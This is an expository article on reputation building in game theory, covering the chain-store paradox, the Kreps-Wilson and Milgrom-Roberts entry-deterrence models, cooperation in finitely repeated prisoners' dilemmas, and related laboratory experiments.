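# Reputation building: how agents shape what others believe about their type

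## What does it mean to build a reputation for being a certain type?

In game theory and economics, an agent builds a reputation when it chooses its actions partly for what others will conclude about it. In the standard example, a shop has branches in many towns, and a rival opens next door to one of them. The shop cuts its prices there so far that both lose money. Sharing the customers would have earned it more in that town, but the price war may still be worth its cost if potential rivals in the other towns hear of it, conclude that this shop fights, and stay out. Kreps and Wilson (1982) observe in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that players may want to look "benevolent" as well as "tough". For example, a trader may honour a bad bargain with later customers in mind. The theory therefore concerns both how self-interested agents come to cooperate and how an agent can profit by passing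 for something it is not.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, mention several real price wars of this kind. Early in the twentieth century, shipping lines sent "fighting ships" against newcomers. IBM used its pricing against firms that made equipment to plug into its computers. Coffee price wars broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's brand into the eastern United States, and these may have kept the company out of New York City. Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is difficult to tell whether the shipping lines cut prices to scare off later entrants. Outsiders, including would-be rivals, can see a price cut but have to guess at the motive.

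### Types, observers and Bayes' rule

A player's type is the private fact about it that others are unsure of: its payoffs, its motives, or the rule it is bound to follow. Two types are enough to describe the shop. A commitment type follows one fixed rule, which here is to fight every rival however much it loses, perhaps because the owner enjoys fighting. The early literature also calls this a "crazy" or "irrational" type. A strategic type weighs present and future profits and dislikes price wars, but may start one to pass for a commitment type. Kreps and Wilson distinguish the two by their payoffs. Their "strong" incumbent profits immediately from a fight, and their "weak" one does not. Milgrom and Roberts instead let the rivals suspect that the firm follows a simple rule of behaviour. The reason the shop would fight makes little difference to a rival deciding whether to enter.

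The shop's rivals are the observers. They watch what it does, update their belief about its type, and act on that belief. The shop's reputation is the probability they assign to its being a given type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, likewise defines a player's reputation as her opponents' belief about her type. According to Milgrom and Roberts, the others use this belief to predict what the player will do next, which is the only reason they care about it.

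Suppose that out of 100 shops that look alike, 10 are commitment types and 90 are strategic, and that a strategic shop fights a rival one time in three. Then all 10 commitment types fight, and so do 30 of the strategic shops. Someone who hears of a fight knows that it came from one of these 40 shops. Ten of the 40 are commitment types, so the shop's reputation for being one rises from 10% to 25%. This calculation is Bayes' rule. If p is the old reputation and f is the probability that a strategic shop fights, a fight changes the reputation to

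p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

A second fight raises it to 50% and a third to 75%. The odds start at 1 to 9 and triple with every fight, because a commitment type is three times as likely to fight as a strategic one. A single refusal reduces the reputation to zero, because a commitment type never refuses. Later fights cannot restore it, because tripling odds of zero still gives zero.

The size of each step depends entirely on that ratio of three to one. If strategic shops had fought every time, all 100 shops would have fought, and a fight would have left the reputation at 10%. Game theorists say that the types pool when they act alike, so observers learn nothing about which is which. If strategic shops had never fought, the types would have separated, and one fight would have taken the reputation to 100%. An action changes beliefs about type only if some types are more likely than others to take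 it. A strategic shop can therefore raise its reputation by fighting only as long as rivals think that many shops like it would have given way.

Pooling can still serve the imitator very well. Rivals who know that both types fight can't tell which type they face, but they are certain that entering will start a price war. Wolitzky makes the general point that a player who always takes the same action can change what others do by convincing them that she will take it, even if they aren't convinced that she is committed to it. Kreps and Wilson note that when a rival stays out, the next one also learns nothing about the shop's type.

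### Three games

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the chain-store game in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). An entrant decides whether to open a shop in a town where an incumbent already operates. If the entrant opens a shop, the incumbent either shares the market or fights.

| What happens | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant (general form) | Incumbent (general form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 | 0 | a |
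| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 2 | 2 | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 | b − 1 | −1 |

The plain numbers are Selten's payoffs, as Rosenthal (1981) reports them in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. The letters are Kreps and Wilson's, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1. The two versions are the same game on different scales, because subtracting a constant from each player's payoffs and then halving them turns Selten's numbers into the general form with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

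The incumbent gives up 2 by fighting instead of sharing, but gains 3 when a rival stays out, so a fight is worthwhile if it deters even one later rival. An entrant gets 1 for certain by staying out and 2 by entering if the incumbent shares, so entering is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. In the example of the 100 shops, the first rival puts that chance at 40% and enters. After one fight the estimate rises to 50%, and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. After two fights it rises to two thirds, and rivals stay out.

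In the trust game, an investor can send money to a trustee. The money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to give back. In one version, the investor has 10 coins, which triple if sent, and the trustee can return half or nothing.

| What happens | Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the money | 10 | 0 |
| Investor sends it, trustee returns half | 15 | 15 |
| Investor sends it, trustee keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

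The investor and the trustee both do better when the investor sends the coins and the trustee returns half than when the investor sends nothing. But once the coins have arrived, the trustee gains most by keeping them all. The investor should therefore send them only if the chance of getting half back is above two thirds. A trustee's reputation for honesty may make the investor that confident.

The donation game is even simpler. A donor can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b (unrelated to the b in the chain-store game). When two players simultaneously decide whether to help each other, with c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

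| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, and *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses the same payoffs to introduce the subject. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. The donation game can also be played with only one player in each pair able to help, among strangers who change partners every round. A donor never meets the same recipient again, so any return for the help has to come from third parties who have heard of it, which theorists call indirect reciprocity.

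### Repetition and equilibrium

A single play of any of these is a stage game. Reputation requires a series of stage games in which later players can see at least some of what happened earlier. Theorists add up payoffs over the series using a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next round counts relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 if it comes next round and 8.1 the round after. A low δ can represent impatience or a high chance that the series ends. A payoff of 1 in every round forever adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. Mailath, like most of the literature, multiplies such sums by 1 − δ to make them comparable with a single round's payoff.

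An incumbent that fights gives up 2 now to gain 3 in each later round that a rival stays out. If one fight deterred only the next rival, fighting would be worthwhile when the discount factor δ is above 2/3. If it deterred every later rival, δ would only need to be above 0.4. The same cut-offs (1/a and 1/(a + 1) in the general form) appear in Kreps and Wilson's treatment of an incumbent that discounts its profits.

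Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. One round of the chain-store game has two equilibria. In the first, the rival enters and the incumbent shares the market. In the second, the incumbent plans to fight any rival, so the rival stays out. The incumbent never has to carry out its plan, so neither side has a reason to change. But if the rival did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 2 by sharing, so it would share. To rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats, theorists require every choice to be the best available at every point the game could reach, even points the players don't expect to reach. When a game has a last move, theorists can find such strategies by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first, taking its outcome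 as settled, and working back to the beginning.

When players are uncertain about types, their best choices depend on their beliefs. Kreps and Wilson therefore use a sequential equilibrium, which specifies strategies and beliefs together. Every choice must be optimal given the beliefs at every point in the game, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an action that no type was going to take, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In that case the theorist has to decide what observers would believe. Kreps and Wilson show that this decision is partly constrained, because some beliefs would give the incumbent a reason to abandon its strategy.

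### Selten's paradox

Selten's story has 20 towns with one potential rival in each. The rivals decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened so far. Everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

In town 20, the incumbent has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The rival anticipates this and enters. In town 19, a fight could be worth its cost only if it kept the town 20 rival out, but that rival will enter regardless. So the incumbent shares in town 19 too, and the rival there enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters, the incumbent never fights, and it collects 20 × 2 = 40.

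Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines the incumbent doing better by fighting the first seven rivals, after which the next nine stay out. Those nine towns bring in 45, already more than the 40 it would earn under the induction, and four towns are still to come. Selten accepted the induction as game theory, but wrote in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* that one cannot expect well-informed players to behave as the theory's clear results require. He gave a psychological explanation, that people make decisions at several levels of rationality and may understand the solution but still do something else.

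The argument seems strangest when many towns remain. Wolitzky imagines 1,000 rivals, the first 100 of whom have entered and been fought. By backward induction, the 101st should still enter, fully confident that the incumbent will share, although that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts trace this confidence to the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In terms of Bayes' rule, the rivals initially assign zero probability to the incumbent being a commitment type, and no number of fights can raise that probability. Trockel says more bluntly that the incumbent cannot make anyone believe it is a predator, because they know it is not.

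Under these assumptions, the same induction makes honesty in a trust game as hard to explain as a shop that fights. If the last round is known, the trustee keeps everything in that round however honest it has been before, so the investor sends nothing. The trustee then has no reason to be honest in the round before, or in any earlier one. Mailath applies the argument to the prisoners' dilemma, where both players refuse to cooperate in every round.

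The assumption of no doubt at all is much stronger than it looks. Rosenthal used to ask people to choose between taking a fixed sum and leaving the outcome to a stranger they knew to be very sensible. The stranger would then choose between nothing for both of them and a million dollars for the person with one dollar for the stranger. The people he asked were always willing to settle for a fixed sum of less than a million. When the stakes are high, people do not rely completely on others to do what is best for themselves. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, later proved that even a very small doubt about the incumbent can be enough to make deterrence work.

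### A belief about type, or a record of deeds

In ordinary speech, a reputation is often just a record of past conduct, such as a shop having fought three times. Economists also use the word loosely for repeated games in which nobody doubts anybody's type. Two players who meet indefinitely may keep cooperating because each expects a single refusal to end the cooperation, and people then say that each has a reputation for cooperating and would lose it by refusing. Mailath objects that the word adds nothing to the formal analysis here. It describes one equilibrium among many, and in others the same players ignore the past. When observers are unsure of a player's type, however, past conduct is evidence about future conduct, and this link is built into the game rather than being a convention the players happen to have settled on.

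In models of indirect reciprocity, a public score or label replaces a belief about the player's type. An assessment rule updates the score after each action. Image scores, the simplest kind, go up when a player helps and down when the player refuses. A player deciding whether to help can use the score without forming a view about anyone's motives.

The same record can support different beliefs about a shop's type. If strategic shops fight one time in three, three fights raise a shop's reputation from 10% to 75%. If strategic shops always fight, the same three fights leave it at 10%, and if they never do, the first fight raises it to 100%. To infer a shop's type from its record, an observer therefore needs some idea of what a strategic shop would have done in the same position, which depends on what it stood to gain.

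## How can a small doubt about a firm's motives deter its rivals?

How much rivals learn about an incumbent from a price war depends on how often a strategic incumbent would fight, and a strategic incumbent decides whether to fight based on what rivals would learn. Kreps and Wilson solve for both at once. They keep the chain-store game with its known last town and change one assumption, so that rivals now think there is a small chance the incumbent gains from fighting. In the equilibrium they find, this doubt keeps rivals out of every town except the last few, even if the incumbent actually loses from every price war.

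### The model

Kreps and Wilson count the rounds backwards, so round 1 is the last, and in round n, n rivals remain, including the current one. The rivals' payoffs take the general form given earlier: 0 for staying out, b for entering if the incumbent shares, and b − 1 for entering if it fights. The incumbent knows its type, which never changes. A weak incumbent has the same payoffs as before, but a strong incumbent's payoffs are new.

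| What happens | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | a | a |
| Incumbent shares | 0 | −1 |
| Incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

The rivals start with a probability p that the incumbent is strong. This is its initial reputation, or prior.

A rival's expected payoff from entering is b minus the chance of a fight, so it enters when it thinks that chance is below b. In the last round only a strong incumbent fights, so the rival stays out if p is above b. In earlier rounds a lower p is enough to keep it out, because a weak incumbent may also fight. With n rounds left, the rival stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below bⁿ. If p equals bⁿ, the rival is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a.

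A strong incumbent always fights. A weak one shares in the last round. Before that, it fights for certain if its reputation is at least bⁿ⁻¹, the level that matters to the next rival. If its reputation is lower, it fights with probability

(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) p / ((1 − p) bⁿ⁻¹).

By Bayes' rule, a fight at this frequency raises the reputation to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. As before, sharing permanently reduces it to zero, and it does not change when a rival stays out.

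### A worked example

Kreps and Wilson work through the case b = 1/2 with a prior of 1/10. The table shows the end of the game. Its last two rows apply if the previous rivals entered and the incumbent fought them.

| Rounds left | Reputation | Level that deters the rival | What the rival does | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 0.031 or less | stays out | 1 | 0.10 |
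| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | stays out | 7/9 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.125 | enters | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | indifferent | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | indifferent | 0 | – |

With five or more rounds left, even a weak incumbent would fight an entrant, so no rival enters or learns whether the incumbent is weak. With four rounds left, a weak incumbent might give in, but the overall chance of a fight is still 80%.

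The third-last rival is the first to enter. It is in the same position as the first rival in the 100-shop example, facing a 40% chance of a fight. If the incumbent shares, it exposes itself as weak, and the last two rivals enter too. If it fights, its reputation rises to 0.25.

When the incumbent's reputation is 0.25, the second-last rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's payoffs, where a = 1.5, it stays out with probability 2/3. If it stays out, the reputation remains at 0.25, which is too low to deter the last rival, so the last rival enters. If the second-last rival enters, a weak incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises its reputation to 0.50, which makes the last rival indifferent. If the last rival then enters, the weak incumbent gives in because it has no more rivals to deter.

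In Selten's 20 towns, the first 17 rivals therefore stay out. A weak incumbent earns 17 × 5 = 85 in those towns and can expect another 6 from the last three, a total of 91. If rivals had no doubt about its motives, it would earn 40.

The weak incumbent has to randomise in round 3 because neither always fighting nor never fighting would be stable. If it always fought, its reputation would stay at 0.10 and the next rival would enter anyway, so the fight would be a waste. If it never fought, a fight would prove the incumbent strong and keep both remaining rivals out, so a weak incumbent would do better to fight. In equilibrium, a fight leaves the next rival indifferent between entering and staying out, and that rival stays out with probability 1/a. Fighting costs the weak incumbent 1 and gains it a × 1/a = 1 on average, so it is indifferent too.

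No player can gain by departing from these strategies. Rivals already choose by comparing the chance of a fight with b. A strong incumbent prefers to fight in the current round, and fighting also means fewer rivals later. A weak incumbent that shares expects nothing more from the rest of the game, because sharing reveals that it is weak and Selten's induction then applies. If it fights, it loses 1 now and can expect to gain at least 1 later. When its reputation is already above bⁿ⁻¹, it expects to gain more than 1, and it fights for certain.

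### Why a longer game does not bring more entry

In the example, a rival enters only if the chance of a fight is at most one half. Because a strong incumbent always fights, each fight at least doubles the incumbent's reputation. Three fights raise it from 0.10 to at least 0.80. After that nobody enters, because the chance that the incumbent is strong is itself above one half. An incumbent that always fights therefore fights at most three times, whether there are 20 towns or 1,000.

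When six or more rounds are left, that is profitable even for a weak incumbent. The price wars cost it at most 3, and it earns at least 3a, which is more, from at least three quiet towns. Rivals can work out that it would certainly fight, so they don't enter. The turning point is six rounds by this rough argument and five in the exact solution.

Making the doubt smaller hardly helps the rivals, because each additional round halves the reputation the incumbent needs. Rivals start entering when nine rounds are left if the prior is one in a thousand, and when 19 are left if it is one in a million. Selten's result, in which rivals enter in every town, returns only if the prior is exactly zero. As the game gets longer, the weak incumbent's average payoff per town approaches *a* for any prior above zero, but it is 0 when the prior is zero.

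The effect is the same whether the incumbent faces many rivals once each or the same rival many times, as long as it knows the rival's payoffs. If the incumbent is also unsure of the rival's payoffs, both sides have a reputation to protect and may fight each other for a long time.

### Firms with different costs

Milgrom and Roberts get the same effect without assuming that any firm might enjoy a price war. Every firm in their model earns less by fighting than by sharing the market, but rivals see a small chance that a firm follows a fixed rule, either always to fight or always to share. Firms also differ in what a price war costs them, and rivals differ in what they could earn elsewhere.

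With this variety, nobody has to randomise. In each round, a firm fights if a price war would cost it less than a certain cut-off, and otherwise shares the market. The cut-off falls towards the end, when fewer towns are left to protect, so a firm that fights late shows that price wars cost it little. Its reputation is the lowest cut-off at which it has fought. Milgrom and Roberts's version also fits the history of price wars better, because a rival with poor alternatives may enter at any time, even if it is sure of a fight. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, nobody enters early, so early price wars never happen.

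They also put a limit on the number of entries, and it does not depend on the number of towns. Suppose every rival could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn by entering unopposed. If the rivals think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm follows the rule of always fighting, a firm that does always fight will face at most 4 entries. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14.

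On antitrust policy, Milgrom and Roberts argue that predatory pricing can be rational for a firm with several similar markets, although many economists had argued that it is irrational and therefore unlikely. They add that a firm whose threat works will seldom have to carry it out, so a lack of price wars is poor evidence that rivals are free to enter.

Deterrence can work even when everyone knows that the incumbent is weak, as long as they are not all sure that the others know it. In another of their examples, two rivals both know that the incumbent would lose by fighting, but the incumbent does not know whether the second rival knows this. Fighting the first rival would cost the incumbent 0.2. If the second rival is uninformed, the fight will keep it out, which is worth 1 to the incumbent. The incumbent thinks there is an even chance of this, so it expects to gain 0.3 by fighting. The first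 rival works this out and stays away, even though it knows the incumbent is weak.

### What rivals believe after a surprise

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not apply if an incumbent shares the market early on, when both types are supposed to fight, or if it fights again after giving in. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals consider the incumbent weak in both cases.

The equilibrium also holds under milder assumptions about the rivals' beliefs. In the example, the reputation of an incumbent that shares early only has to fall below 1/16. If the rivals were more forgiving, a weak incumbent would share early to avoid the price war, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Similarly, if an incumbent gives in with three rounds left and then fights in the next one, its reputation can recover, but must not exceed one half.

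If rivals hold stranger beliefs, the outcome can be completely different. In Kreps and Wilson's example, with two rounds, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3, the first rival enters and both types of incumbent share, because the last rival would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson exclude this by requiring that a fight never lower the incumbent's reputation. The equilibrium outcome is then unique, except when the prior is exactly a power of b. The requirement seems reasonable, since a strong incumbent is at least as likely as a weak one to fight when nobody expects it. Milgrom and Roberts don't need it, because their rule-bound firm fights whatever the rivals believe. A fight therefore always has positive probability, and rivals can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after seeing one.

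### Does the choice of type dictate the answer?

A more serious worry is that the theorist chooses what the rivals are unsure about. Wolitzky points out that if the rivals suspected only that the incumbent might be bound to share every market, nothing would change. Kreps and Wilson suspected, without proof, that a well-chosen small uncertainty could produce any result the theorist wanted.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved something close to this for players who all stay for the whole game and move simultaneously. They start from any pattern of play that gives each player more, on average, than some equilibrium of a single round. They then define a commitment type that plays its part as long as everyone else does, and switches permanently to that equilibrium after any departure.

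If each player has a small chance of being this type, strategic players will also follow the pattern until near the end. A player that departs from it gains once and then gets the poorer payoff in every remaining round, while a player that conforms has at least a small chance of getting the better payoff to the end, because the others may all be commitment types. With enough rounds left, that chance is worth more than the single gain. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, one type could support a pattern in which both players always help, and another could support one in which A always helps and B helps every other time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin use a more elaborate type to reach any payoffs above the lowest that each player can force on the other.

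The theory therefore can't predict what happens without some view of which types are likely. Fudenberg and Maskin still find it useful for judging an outcome by the kind of irrationality it requires. The chain store model does fairly well by this standard. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that the model's commitment type needs only unusual payoffs in the single-round game, since a firm that gains from every fight will fight every time. Milgrom and Roberts also say that their equilibrium would be qualitatively the same if rivals considered further types, such as firms that fight until a certain number of towns are left and then stop. Later work bounds a patient player's payoff when observers consider many commitment types at once.

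Weinstein and Yildiz show that any fixed plan, however odd, can be the only reasonable one for a player that maximises its payoffs, given suitable beliefs about what those payoffs are. Their construction relies on players not knowing their own payoffs. The result makes odd types harder to dismiss as crazy, but it does not identify which ones rivals should worry about.

They also show that a doubt can be too small in another sense. If every possible type has payoffs very close to the original ones, no reputation effect appears, however long the game, in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior actions. The doubt in Kreps and Wilson's model is small only in probability, because a strong incumbent prefers fighting to sharing and so has very different payoffs from a weak one.

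### If the firm can choose its commitment

Milgrom and Roberts suggest that rivals may wonder whether the firm has bound itself to fight, for instance by giving its managers contracts that reward fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, ask whether a firm that could bind itself in this way would want to. In their model, there is a small chance that the incumbent can irrevocably choose in advance which towns it will fight in. Rivals see its plan, but with a small chance of mistaking any plan for any other. The model is otherwise the same as Kreps and Wilson's. Every rival enters and no incumbent ever fights, as in Selten's paradox.

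Such a small error matters because, in equilibrium, the rivals already know which plan a committed firm would choose. If they see a different plan, they assume they have misread it, so changing the plan does not change what they expect.

In the last town where a committed firm plans to fight, a weak incumbent would share, since all later rivals will enter anyway. Until then the weak incumbent has copied the committed firm, so the rivals have learned nothing and still think commitment unlikely. The rival in this town therefore enters, and the committed firm must fight a price war that deters nobody. It would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan. The same argument applies to whichever fight comes last, so the plan cannot include any fights.

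Adolph and Wolfstetter extend a result by Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player sees the move with even slight noise. Bagwell's result may be less robust than it sounds. Van Damme and Hurkens show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that his game also has an equilibrium with randomisation, in which the first mover keeps almost all of its advantage when the noise is small. Adolph and Wolfstetter do not allow random commitments, but acknowledge that allowing them might bring back a similar equilibrium. People don't seem to play as Bagwell predicts either. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* used four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and the behaviour of experienced players did not support his result.

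Even so, Adolph and Wolfstetter expose a gap in the original explanation. It works for a firm that is aggressive by nature, perhaps because of its owner's temper. If the firm instead chooses to become aggressive to deter rivals, one also has to explain how they can tell that it really has.

### If rivals have other sources of information

In all these models except Adolph and Wolfstetter's, rivals learn about the incumbent only from how it responds to entry. In practice, they may also read its accounts or talk to its former managers. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news of this kind to the chain-store game by letting everyone see a noisy signal of the incumbent's type after every round. If the incumbent is weak, the news gradually weakens its reputation, even if it always fights.

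They find that deterrence in long games then depends on the cost of a price war. Below a certain cost, any initial reputation still keeps rivals out if the game is long enough. Above that cost, an incumbent with a low reputation faces entry from the first round, however long the game. If that incumbent is weak, rivals enter in almost every town.

Patience does not remove this limit. When b = 1/2, a fight raises even a patient incumbent's reputation to twice the level below which rivals enter, so they stay out for only a few rounds, until the news lowers it to that level again. By Dilmé and Kolb's formula, a very patient incumbent with Selten's payoffs can deter every rival in a long game if the news takes more than about 1.7 rounds, on average, to halve a weak incumbent's odds of being strong. If a fight costs five times what a quiet town brings in, the news has to take more than six rounds.

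## Can the same doubt sustain cooperation in a game with a known end?

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction predicts that both players will defect (refuse to cooperate) in every round, just as it predicts entry in every town of the chain-store game. The chain-store game has a second equilibrium, in which an empty threat keeps rivals out, but Rasmussen explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games* (2006) that in the repeated dilemma even empty threats can't produce any other outcome. Yet people in experiments usually cooperate for a while, and earn more than they would if both always defected.

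Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain cooperation in a game with a known end by the same kind of doubt that deters rivals in the chain-store models. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Even if both players are selfish, they will then cooperate until near the end.

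### Why the number of defections has a limit

A and B play N rounds and add up their payoffs without discounting. A's payoff comes first in the table.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1 + g |
| A defects | 1 + g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects. Kreps and colleagues assume that g − ℓ is less than 1, so the players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Halving the donation game's payoffs gives g = ℓ = 0.5. B initially believes with probability p that A is committed to tit-for-tat. Nobody doubts that B is strategic.

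If A ever defects after B has cooperated, B knows that A is strategic, because tit-for-tat never does that. The usual backward induction then applies, so both players defect and get 0 in every remaining round. A strategic A also defects after B defects, as tit-for-tat would, because cooperating would reveal that A is strategic and give A a lower payoff in that round.

B can try cooperating at little risk. Suppose it cooperates until A defects on it and then defects for good. With n rounds left, B earns n if A is committed to tit-for-tat and loses at most ℓ if A is strategic, because A can exploit it only once. B can therefore expect at least pn − ℓ. If B defected in the previous round, it must first endure A's retaliation, so it can expect at least p(n − 1) − 2ℓ.

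A strategic A can secure almost as much by playing tit-for-tat. After exploiting A once, B can't do so again until it has cooperated in a round where A defects, so A's total is never more than 1 + g + ℓ below B's. With n rounds left, A can expect at least p(n − 1) − 3ℓ − (1 + g).

Now suppose B has just cooperated and A is tempted to defect. Defecting earns A at most 1 + g, and nothing afterwards. Cooperating may lose it ℓ now, but it keeps its reputation, and what it can expect from the remaining rounds grows with their number. Cooperating is better whenever

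n > 2 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ) / p.

In the donation game with p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 52. While more than 52 rounds remain, a strategic A always acts like tit-for-tat, so the types pool and A's reputation stays at 10%.

B might still defect early. In the example, B gains 1.5 from its first defection, gets nothing while it goes on defecting, and loses 0.5 when it returns to cooperating and A retaliates. A spell of k defections therefore earns B 1 over k + 1 rounds, which is k less than cooperation would have earned. B can guarantee itself at least N − 52.5 by cooperating from the start, and it can't earn much more than N however it plays, so it will defect early at most about 53 times. A answers each of these defections with one of its own. Including the last 52 rounds, at most about 160 rounds can contain a defection, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 20,000. Lengthening the game only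 adds rounds at the beginning, where A is already acting like tit-for-tat.

Early defections leave both players worse off, so if we exclude equilibria that are worse for both than some other equilibrium, A and B cooperate in every round until 53 are left. Even this limit overstates how long defection lasts. In one of Kreps and colleagues' examples, B is almost certain that A plays tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but their formula allows for ten rounds of defection.

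### Which doubts work

In the chain-store game, rivals only had to suspect that the incumbent enjoyed fighting. The equivalent here is to suspect that a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, so that g is negative, but this works less well. If only one player is suspected of this preference, both defect in every round. If both are, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to, and the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, cooperates first whatever it expects, and rewards a partner who cooperates.

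Cooperation can last even if B knows that A is strategic, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling B, and B acts as if fooled because it earns more that way. Kreps and colleagues add another layer, in which A knows that B knows but B is not sure that A knows this. The two still cooperate until near the end, and both gain.

In both this game and the chain-store game, a strategic player copies a commitment type, but here the other player benefits from the doubt. In the chain-store game, a rival that stays out gets 0 when it could have earned b from an incumbent it knew to be weak, so the rivals would gain if one of them exposed the incumbent. In a donation game of 1,000 rounds with p = 0.1, B can count on at least 947.5 (in the halved payoffs) but would get 0 if it were sure that A was strategic, so B has good reason to leave A's reputation intact.

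Small doubts also seem less effective at sustaining cooperation than at sustaining deterrence. With a prior of one in a thousand, Kreps and colleagues' formula guarantees cooperation only while more than about 5,000 rounds remain, though the true figure may be much lower. The corresponding figure for deterrence in the chain-store example is nine.

Players who have no doubts about each other can still cooperate if they have something else to lose. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), each player can leave money with a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns it at the end unless someone has broken the agreed pattern. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, these deposits can sustain cooperation in games of only two or three rounds.

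### Lending and price wars in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender chose whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan chose whether to repay it. Borrowers usually earned more by reneging, but the experimenters set a small probability that a borrower would have payoffs that made repaying the better choice. In equilibrium, the other borrowers repay at first to pass for this honest type, then renege increasingly often towards the end.

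After many repetitions, people played roughly as predicted, except that borrowers kept repaying for longer and repaid more often. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders believed there was an extra 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because participants brought it to the experiment.

An experimenter can only estimate a homemade prior from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the estimate needs testing on other data. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a version of the same game. They got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. They also found that the prior estimated from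 Camerer and Weigelt's experiment did not match the estimates from their own.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight periods. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, as reputation building would predict, but they did so even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. The early fights also fit the theory poorly, because in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium early rivals stay out unless the incumbent's initial reputation is very low.

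A monopolist may also fight to teach entrants that entry is unprofitable, which they can learn without any theory about its type. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) models some players as simply learning from experience which actions are profitable, and more far-sighted players as exploiting this. When fitted to data from repeated chain-store games, the model predicted behaviour better than one based on types. In both explanations, fighting is an investment in later rounds, so evidence that people fight early and give in late can't distinguish between the two.

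### Cooperation in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player. Everyone made 200 choices. One group played 20 matches of ten rounds, with a new partner for each match. Two more groups did the same, but one had a 50% chance and the other a 0.1% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. A fourth group changed partners after every round and so could not build a reputation.

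People cooperated most when the computer was a likely partner and least when they changed partners every round, as Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). By the end of the session, in all three groups that played ten-round matches, more than 60% cooperated in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last, as one would expect from Kreps and colleagues' theory. A 0.1% chance of meeting the computer made no significant difference compared with no computer, perhaps because people already thought the chance that a human partner would reciprocate was much higher than 0.1%.

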